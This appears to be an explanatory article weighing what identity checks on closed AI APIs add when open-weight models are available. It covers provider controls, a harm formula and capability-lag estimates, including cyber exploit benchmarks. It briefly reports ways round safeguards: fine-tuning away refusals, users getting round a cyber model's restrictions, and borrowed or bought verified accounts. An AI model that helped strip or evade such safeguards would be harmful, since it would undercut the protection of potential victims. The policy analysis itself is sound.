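# Open-weight models and what identity checks on AI APIs still add

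## Open-weight models, closed APIs and identity checks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and other people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Since 2025, some companies that sell access to closed models have asked certain customers to prove their identity with a passport or company papers before using particular models or features. Critics say these checks add little, because a person who fails or refuses one can download a model of similar ability and run it without an account.

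### Downloading a model and sending it requests

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The developer finds the weights by training, which is the expensive part. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 405 gigabytes, which is the memory needed to load the model at reduced precision, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). A file of that size fits on an ordinary external hard drive, but the machines that can run the model cost far more than the drive.

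A closed model's weights never leave the company or its partners. A customer's software sends a request over the internet to an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program uses another), and the company's machines run the model and send back the answer. Every request carries a key that ties it to an account. A chatbot in a browser normally works in much the same way, with a login instead of a key.

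Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between running a model on one's own hardware (local hosting), renting cloud machines to run it, and using managed hosting, where another organisation runs it and often charges by the amount of text. For open-weight models, renting cloud machines requires an account with the cloud provider, and users of a managed service send requests under an account, just as a closed model's customers do. In both cases, the company providing the service could ask for identification. Local hosting involves no such company, and Solaiman and colleagues call locally hosted models "less monitorable or not monitorable".

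In December 2026, the leading closed models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models trail them by some months and come from China. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China has embraced open-weight releases. DeepSeek is among the best-known Chinese developers. In early 2025, its v3 model and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were the top open-weight models on a Stanford University leaderboard.

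### What a developer can do only while it hosts the model

When OpenAI revised its usage rules in October 2026, it described some protections as built into the model and others as dependent on the systems and people around it, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a protection of the first kind. Huxiu places traffic screening, control of API keys, logs, human review and abuse investigations in the second. A developer that publishes its weights loses the second kind, at least for people who run their own copy. The refusal training remains in the published model, but it is weak protection because a person with the weights can keep training the model until it stops refusing.

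Filtering is the clearest example of the control a company keeps by hosting its model. The company can run a second program over each request and answer, block what looks dangerous, and tighten the filter for every customer overnight. Someone running a downloaded copy decides whether to use a filter.

The host can also keep and read logs. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Logs let a company review an account's past activity, which matters when the first sign of trouble appears elsewhere.

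Providers can also suspend accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a much broader operation, which included misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. How much the ban hindered the operators depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. If an account requires only an email address, a banned user can return with a new address. An identity check is meant to make the ban apply to the person as well as the account.

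Finally, the host can withdraw the model. In June 2026 Trump administration officials forced Anthropic to take its newest cybersecurity model offline, on the grounds that users could get round its safety restrictions, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026). Nobody can withdraw a published model this way, because the copies people have already made keep working even if its developer deletes the download page.

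### Levels of identity check

An identity check is any step that ties an account to a verified person or organisation. Some steps prove much more than others. Almost any paid online service asks for an email address and a payment card, which tie an account to somebody only loosely. The stronger steps in the table below follow the requirements in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

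| Check | What the customer supplies | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | A working inbox | Somebody can read mail sent there | Who that is |
| Payment card | Card details that a bank accepts | A bank or card company issued the card | Whether the user stole or borrowed it |
| Government ID | A passport, driving licence or identity card, often with a selfie | A named person exists and, with the selfie, matches the document | Who uses the account later, and for what |
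| Company records | Legal name, address, registration or tax number, proof of authority to act | The organisation exists and the applicant may speak for it | Which employee or client sends the requests |
| Vetting of purpose | An account of the organisation's activities or intended use | What the customer says it will do, and whether its records fit | Whether it keeps to that |

Both companies require the original, physical document and reject photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital IDs, which makes leaked passport images harder to use. The selfie guards against the use of someone else's genuine passport. Neither requirement helps against a person who passes the check honestly and then gives someone else the password.

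Identity checks on AI APIs are modelled on a banking practice known as "know your customer" (KYC), in which a bank verifies its clients and then continues to monitor their conduct. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, from April 2025, Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe compared OpenAI's check to cryptocurrency's version of the KYC rules. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner was less enthusiastic and called the check a "baby step". Litan pointed out that criminals can hijack the credentials of a customer who has already passed, so somebody also has to watch the account for abnormal behaviour. That is a fair point, and it fits the banking analogy because KYC includes monitoring as well as verification. A company can do that monitoring only when the model runs on machines it can observe.

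### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI introduced its identity check, Verified Organization, in April 2025. Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) that developers who passed got access to advanced models and extra capabilities. Applicants needed a government ID from a supported country, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations might not qualify. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum later said in the thread *Cannot Access Business Tier or Fine-Tune GPT-4.1 / GPT-4o / o1* that o3 and GPT-5, two of the company's stronger models of 2025, required the check.

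The rules have since become broader and stricter. By November 2026 OpenAI was asking for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product, feature, model or programme. Advertisers, for instance, need only business verification. The company may compare a firm's documents with official registration or tax records and screen the firm for risk. One individual can now verify only one account or organisation. The old rule allowed one verification every 90 days, so a single willing ID-holder could verify about four organisations a year, which would have helped anyone selling verified accounts.

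Even after a customer passes the identity check, OpenAI may require a separate review for some models, and approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another. Nobody can manually override a refusal, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, and a customer who fails keeps any access they already had. Separately, OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services, and it makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

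Anthropic started later and has been vaguer about who must comply. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) that the company began checking identities in April 2026. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects the documents. Anthropic says that users may see a verification prompt when they open certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. It does not list the capabilities. By November it was verifying organisations as well as individuals.

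Many Claude users have never been asked for ID. When Anthropic added ID checks to its privacy policy in June, a spokesperson said the change affected a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can also check users who access Claude from a country it does not serve or who resell it without authorisation. As of 12 November, the company had not published how many checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed after them, so outsiders cannot tell how often a check catches anyone.

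*Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a policy in force since 12 November bars the use of Claude in regions Anthropic does not support, including China. The policy also bars organisations that are registered or headquartered in those regions, and organisations that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. A passport is weak evidence of where a user is or who owns their organisation. Several Russian passport holders said they lost their accounts after completing the identity check, including a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Claude is available. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. The earlier wording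 of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed an unsupported location, a user under 18, and breaches of the company's usage policy or terms of service as possible reasons for a ban after verification.

OpenAI said in 2025 that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that it was adding identity verification "to mitigate unsafe use of AI" while still offering advanced capabilities to developers at large. Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law, and that it does not train its models on the identity data. Neither company names a particular threat in these statements. IT Brew asked OpenAI which threats had prompted the check and got no answer, but it noted a Bloomberg report from January 2025 that people whom Microsoft's researchers linked to DeepSeek had extracted large amounts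 of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI may well also want to protect its product from rivals.

### Keeping out, letting in and keeping a record

People who argue about identity checks often have different jobs in mind, and open-weight models bear on each of them differently.

One purpose of identity checks is to keep certain people out. Under Anthropic's rules on region and ownership, a customer found to be ineligible loses access. The critics' point is strongest here, because the person turned away can go elsewhere. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, analysts at the research firm Forrester expected that some users might move to vendors that don't ask for ID, or host models themselves with a tool such as Ollama. They were thinking of customers annoyed by the process as much as of criminals. In the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, one developer who objected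 to OpenAI's check worried about what would happen to the biometric data if the verification firm went bankrupt or was hacked.

An identity check can also give some users access to more than the general public gets. OpenAI's organisation verification mostly works this way, since a developer who fails it keeps the access they already had. So does Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is meant for security professionals. These checks let a company offer some people capabilities it would hesitate to offer everyone. A downloadable model makes such a check pointless only if it matches those extra capabilities, and a model that merely rivals the ordinary product may not.

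Identity checks can still help link an account's logged requests to a person. Forrester expected Anthropic to benefit from easier and more accurate tracking of users, as well as from deterrence. Persona holds the ID and the selfie, but Anthropic can consult the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, and may have to disclose identity data in response to valid legal process. A check can provide this link even if it never turns anyone away. However, it covers only activity that passes through the account, and no one logs what a person does with a downloaded model at home.

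The record is also useless if the verified customer is a reseller, which sells access through accounts it controls, because the name on file is then the reseller's. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any service that passes on direct access to its models to get its approval first. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). According to Huxiu, aligning enforcement means that a user banned by one service should be barred from the others too.

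## The argument that checks add little, and how to calculate what they add

The case against identity checks on closed models consists of three premises about open-weight models and a conclusion:

1. For the harmful task in question, some open-weight model is about as capable as the closed one.
2. Anyone can run that open-weight model without an account.
3. People who are refused the closed model will switch to it.
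4. So the check burdens honest users and stops few others.

Critics seldom set out all four steps. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, defends open-weight models as tools for dissidents and journalists, and states the second premise without qualification: "no one can stop you from downloading a local model". A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, combines the first two. It puts open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and notes that people can download them anonymously, so "bad actors have access by default". The post criticises an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Most of the defences he proposes rest on the assumption that attackers cannot get the weights, as does an identity check on an API.

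Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, raises a different objection, which is about tracing people. After a hacker stole data from South Korean financial firms in the autumn of 2026, the security company CrowdStrike traced a suspect through folders the hacker had left open on the internet. "No identity register for AI users would have done the job any better," Avis wrote. The case gives little support to the premise that attackers can manage without closed models, because the hacker was using Anthropic's Claude Code alongside a free Chinese hacking tool.

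The first two premises also have to hold for the same model. Gladstein concedes that the small models anyone can run on a phone are too weak to power the personal agents activists need. The open-weight models that come close to the leading closed ones need much larger machines, which many people would have to rent through an account.

### Capability gaps, convenience and attribution

Defenders of checks have three replies. One is that the open-weight model is often worse at the task that matters. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, which put open-weight models less than a year behind. Security researchers said even that gap might help companies with closed models find and patch flaws before attackers with open-weight models can exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*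 (October 2026) calls the present a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary advantage. On this view, a check gives defenders more time, which helps only if they use it.

The gap matters most for the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. A check on such a model keeps its value until a downloadable model can do the same.

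The February forum post quotes a much bolder version of this reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo thought a minor lab might publish a model in 2028 as good as the best one from February 2027, but that far stronger closed systems would by then probably discover and shut down any terrorist group using it. The post's author answers that this would require something close to global surveillance of people who run open-weight models, which few AI leaders will advocate and no country could impose alone. That is a serious objection to relying on the gap for safety in general, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a check can delay some attackers.

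The next reply is that hosted models are more convenient. A hosted model works within minutes, while running a large one takes hardware and some skill, and plenty of people give up when a task becomes tedious. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the closely related question of when a company can weaken its safeguards against misuse without adding to the total risk, because a rival's equally capable model already lacks them. For that to hold, bad actors would have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it with little friction. Williams and colleagues rate both conditions "questionable" and single out the move from a closed model to an open one as potentially costly. Some attackers may stay with a famous model even when an obscure one would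 serve them better.

Managed services that host open-weight models remove most of that friction, but they require users to have an account again. The critics therefore can't assume that the same user has both complete anonymity and complete convenience.

The last reply is that the name behind a verified account may help investigators identify who was responsible after harm has come to light. Avis's bank hacker shows that they can sometimes do so without a verified name. But this is a single case of an unusually careless attacker, and CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in its identification.

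### From marginal risk to marginal value

All of these replies depend on comparing the world with the check to the same world without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the standard method for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, to make the debate about publishing model weights more rigorous. They define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the risk they add beyond what closed models, web search and other existing technology already pose. Their assessment has six steps, each with a counterpart for assessing a safeguard.

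| Step | For publishing a model's weights | For an identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Whom would the check stop, and from doing what? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open-weight models? | How much harm could the same person do without the checked model? |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws? | What would limit the harm if the company dropped the check? |
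| Marginal effect | What do open-weight models add to the risk? | What harm does the check avert? |
| Adaptation | How easily could defenders respond to the new risk? | How would the people it stops respond, for example by switching models or buying a verified account? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Which guesses does the answer depend on? | Which guesses does the answer depend on? |

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two harms that show how much the answer can vary. One was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Open-weight image models had already produced vast amounts of it, many of them could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and users could easily get round their guardrails. An identity check on a closed image generator would prevent very little of this harm, because the people it refused would have an excellent substitute on their own phone or laptop. The platforms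 that distribute the images are a better place to act.

The other was automated searching for software flaws. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low and knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with them. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgement is too old to rely on. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools than attackers, which remains important. A trusted-access programme for verified security professionals, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, is one way to preserve that advantage.

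Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating closed models as safe by definition, since people can bypass API safeguards too. Likewise, if most attackers get through an identity check with borrowed passports or bought accounts, the check prevents little harm, even where no open-weight model is nearly as capable as the closed one.

When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not by themselves show that open-weight models had raised the risk, not that the studies were wrong. Many confident claims for and against identity checks would fail the same test. Often, a description of the attacker is missing. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should specify the attacker before they test a model, and lists six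 attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A novice with a laptop and a free weekend differs in almost all of these from a funded team with a year to spare, and how well an open-weight model can replace an API model is very different for each.

### A simple model

The comparison can be put into a formula with five quantities:

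- **N** is the number of attempts to misuse the closed model.
- **h** is the average harm each attempt would do.
- **b** is the share of attempts the check stops.
- **s** is the share of the people stopped who switch to an open-weight model.
- **r** is the open-weight model's success at the task relative to the closed one, so that r = 1 means it is just as good.

If nobody could switch, the check would prevent N·h·b of harm. The people who do switch go on to cause N·h·b·s·r of it anyway. Taking the second amount from the first gives

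**Harm prevented = N·h·b·(1 − s·r)**

Attribution needs its own term, because it concerns the people who get past the check and misuse the closed model under an account. They make up the remaining share, 1 − b. Let t be the share of their misuse that investigators can trace thanks to the check, and d the share of the traced harm that tracing averts, for instance because a ban or an arrest cuts a campaign short. Then

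**Harm averted by attribution = N·h·(1 − b)·t·d**

The table below is based on 100 attempts (N = 100), one unit of harm per attempt (h = 1) and a check that stops 60% of attempts (b = 0.6). For attribution, t and d are both 0.5. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Share who switch (s) | Relative success (r) | Harm prevented by refusal | Harm averted by attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
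| 0.9 | 0.9 | 11.4 | 10 | 21.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 10 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 33 | 10 | 43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The bottom row shows the critics' case in its pure form, where everyone who is refused switches to an open-weight model that is just as good, so refusing people achieves nothing. Attribution still averts 10 units, because some people misuse the closed model anyway and leave a record.

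The value of refusal depends on the product of s and r, so the check keeps much of its value if either is low. In the second row, nearly everyone switches, but the substitute is poor and the check still prevents 43.8 of a possible 60 units. In the third, the substitute is good, but half the people never use it. For the check to lose nine-tenths of its value, s·r has to reach 0.9, so s and r must each be at least 0.9 and at least one must be higher. That is plausible for fake sexual imagery but much less so for a task that only the newest closed models can do.

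Using average values of s and r can overstate what checks prevent, because the people most willing to switch are often those who get the most out of an open-weight model. Suppose half the attempts come from experts, for whom s and r are both 1, and half from novices, for whom both are 0.2. Both averages are 0.6, and the formula then gives 38.4 units prevented. Calculating each group separately gives 28.8, all from the novices, because refusing the experts prevents nothing. Anyone using the formula should run it once for each kind of attacker, with a higher h for the experts if they do more damage.

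Raising one term also lowers the other. Stopping one more attempt gains 1 − s·r but loses t·d, because the person stopped no longer leaves a trail on the closed model. With s and r both at 0.9, the gain is 0.19 and the loss 0.25, so a company would avert slightly more harm by verifying everyone and turning nobody away (25 units) than by stopping 60% of attempts (21.4). With r at 0.3, the gain rises to 0.73, and stopping more attempts clearly averts more harm. In practice, a person who knows that the company has their passport may leave voluntarily, which has the same effect as a refusal, so a company can't count on every misuser staying on its model even if it turns nobody away.

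A refused user may go to another company's closed model that requires no ID, so s and r should describe the best alternative available, whether or not its weights are public. The formula also misses some of the harm a check can prevent when attackers combine models. Williams and colleagues think two risky models used together would probably offer some extra benefit, so an attacker who already has an open-weight model may still gain from access to a closed one. The value of t should count only the tracing that the check makes possible. For Avis's bank hacker it would be close to zero, since the exposed folders led CrowdStrike to a suspect anyway.

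### Setting the cost to honest users against it

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risks with the benefits. A calculation of the harm that identity checks prevent is likewise incomplete unless it includes the burden on honest users.

Suppose each unit of harm is a fraud that costs its victim $10,000, and the check requires verifying 10,000 honest customers. In the first row of the table, refusal prevents $114,000 of fraud, or $11.40 per honest customer. If the average customer's time, trouble and lost privacy are worth more than that, the check does more harm than good, unless attribution makes up the difference. With r at 0.3, the break-even point rises to $43.80. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, even a small chance of preventing it would justify a lot of inconvenience.

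An average also doesn't show how unevenly the burden of checks falls. Most customers lose only a few minutes, but a few lose a great deal. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *We need to talk about org verification*, one developer complained that face scans could stay on file for up to three years and that OpenAI could retrieve a customer's ID from the verification company. Gladstein points out that paid closed models generally require a card from a bank the company trusts, which by Gladstein's estimate excludes billions of people, and that governments can ask AI companies for information about their users. Attribution is therefore dangerous for dissidents, because the same record that helps investigators find a fraudster can help a hostile government find an activist. A rise in t thus increases both the benefits and the harms of checks.

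The critics' own premises limit this burden on honest users, however. If an open-weight model is as good and as easy to use as the closed one, an honest person who refuses to show a passport can switch to it and lose little. If it isn't, losing access to the closed model hurts honest users but also hinders attackers. An open-weight model could be good at the harmful task and bad at the honest one, or the reverse, but without some such difference it is hard to maintain that a check is both useless against attackers and a severe loss to everybody else. The remaining burden falls mainly on people who want or need the closed model and hand over their documents to get it.

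### Two arguments that depend on each other

The formula takes the supply of open-weight models as given. Critics of identity checks do the same when they say that checking customers changes little because people can already download an open-weight model. Defenders of open release often make the matching assumption about closed models. They argue that publishing one more model of similar ability changes little because people can already misuse the closed ones.

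Take the 100 attempts again, and assume that the closed and open-weight models are perfect substitutes. The open-weight developer has not yet published its model. If only the closed model's company acts, by adding a check, the people it stops use the open-weight model and the check prevents no harm. If only the open-weight developer acts, by withholding its model, the same people use the unchecked closed model, and again no harm is prevented. If both act, they prevent 60 units of harm. Each can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve nothing, but if both decline to act for that reason, all 60 units of harm still occur.

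The argument stops being circular once we specify who is deciding, and when. A company considering a check next month has to accept every open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them. But if closed models of the same ability sit behind checks, publishing the next open-weight model adds back 60 units of harm, and its developer can no longer argue that it adds nothing. So a check that does nothing about models already downloaded may still affect the case for publishing new ones. A government that can regulate both open-weight and closed models has even less reason to treat either as fixed.

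Some proposals take this wider view. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that any rationale for government supervision of safety controls on closed models also applies to open ones, in response to the common claim that controls on open-weight models would be pointless because their weights are public. Anthropic has called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya considered defensible in principle. Testing both kinds would at least provide a common baseline for comparing them. Zhang notes that such baselines are often hard to establish, which makes marginal-risk comparisons easy to misread.

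### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

Several AI companies have written this kind of reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

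OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in a given area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause could cover an identity check, because the framework's list of possible safeguards against malicious users includes "trust-based access", meaning access only for people who will not misuse the model.

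The requirement to stay more protective than the rival guarantees little when the rival's model has open weights. Anyone running a private copy can remove its safeguards, so almost any check on a hosted model would be more protective. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It still used the framework in September to classify Astra.

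Other companies build the comparison into their thresholds. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's rule that a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this rule means that no model with an equally capable rival could reach that level. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft takes available open-weight models into account when it estimates what its own model adds.

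Anthropic had a clause much like OpenAI's until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plan for chemical and biological weapons risks includes access controls for trusted users, whom it exempts from some filters, so a rival's open-weight release would not by itself free Anthropic from that plan. The company can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model when it considers the industry-wide risk high, but it must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

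GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but on balance favors honesty about constraints over promises a company won't keep. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve frameworks and warned that measuring risk against competitors could enable "collective weakening of standards over time". Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A single careless developer might set the baseline for everyone, or many small relaxations, each reasonable on its own, might add up to a large one. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

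Before a company can use such a clause, it also has to know how capable the rival's model is. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this reliably, since companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

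## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Most published comparisons of open-weight and closed models express the gap in months. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates made since late 2025 range from about two to ten months. They vary because the lag differs from one ability to another, and also because studies test and count in different ways.

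### Measuring a lag

To measure the lag, a tester runs an open-weight model on a test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between their release dates.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As an example, the table compares the ECI score of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with those of some earlier closed models.

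| Model | Type | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

GPT-5 scores just below Kimi K2.6's 151.6, so Gemini 3 Pro is the first closed model in the table to reach that level. Gemini 3 Pro came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, a lag of about five months.

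That figure is imprecise because closed models' scores rise in jumps, so a small error in an open-weight model's score can shift the lag by months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the score were two points lower, the matching closed model would be GPT-5 and the lag would be 256 days. If it were four points higher, the match would be GPT-5.3 Codex and the lag would be 74 days. An average over several open-weight models is more reliable than the lag of any one of them.

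The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it in days, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. It will grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Measuring only on release days therefore makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are on an average day.

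### Estimates for general ability

In October 2025, Luke Emberson estimated that open-weight models were around three months behind closed ones on average (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). By May 2026 the gap was slightly larger. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

Raschka's figures for individual releases vary more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at release. An organisation that won't use Chinese models therefore faces a lag about three months longer, though an attacker is unlikely to rule those models out.

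Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap moves in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. In each era, one closed lab jumped ahead with a new method, and other developers then worked out how to copy it. By their measurements, the time open-weight models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Two halvings are weak evidence for a forecast. The cycle is more useful for judging an identity check, because it implies that the lag is longest just after a closed lab has found a new method.

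### Estimates for hacking

A general index can mislead about a particular harm. Researchers have measured the lag most closely for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, and in July 2026 it released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude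 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Based on both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

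AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in closed models' hacking ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest gains the institute had ever seen.

An early indication came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's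 machine. The leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Private testing by Irregular showed a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks but produced no verified solutions on the hardest set.

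Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but failed completely at the most serious kind of exploit, so its general score was a poor guide to its ability to write exploits. The Decoder conjectures that Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that it led the open-weight models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They add that some scores rest on only a few tests.

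The 6–7 months is the lag as of October. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August. If its weights were public by then, its lag at release was closer to four to five and a half months, which is well within AISI's range. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also treat GLM-5.3 as having reached the kind of ability that Mythos Preview introduced about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch AI's scores broadly support their view, with GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview.

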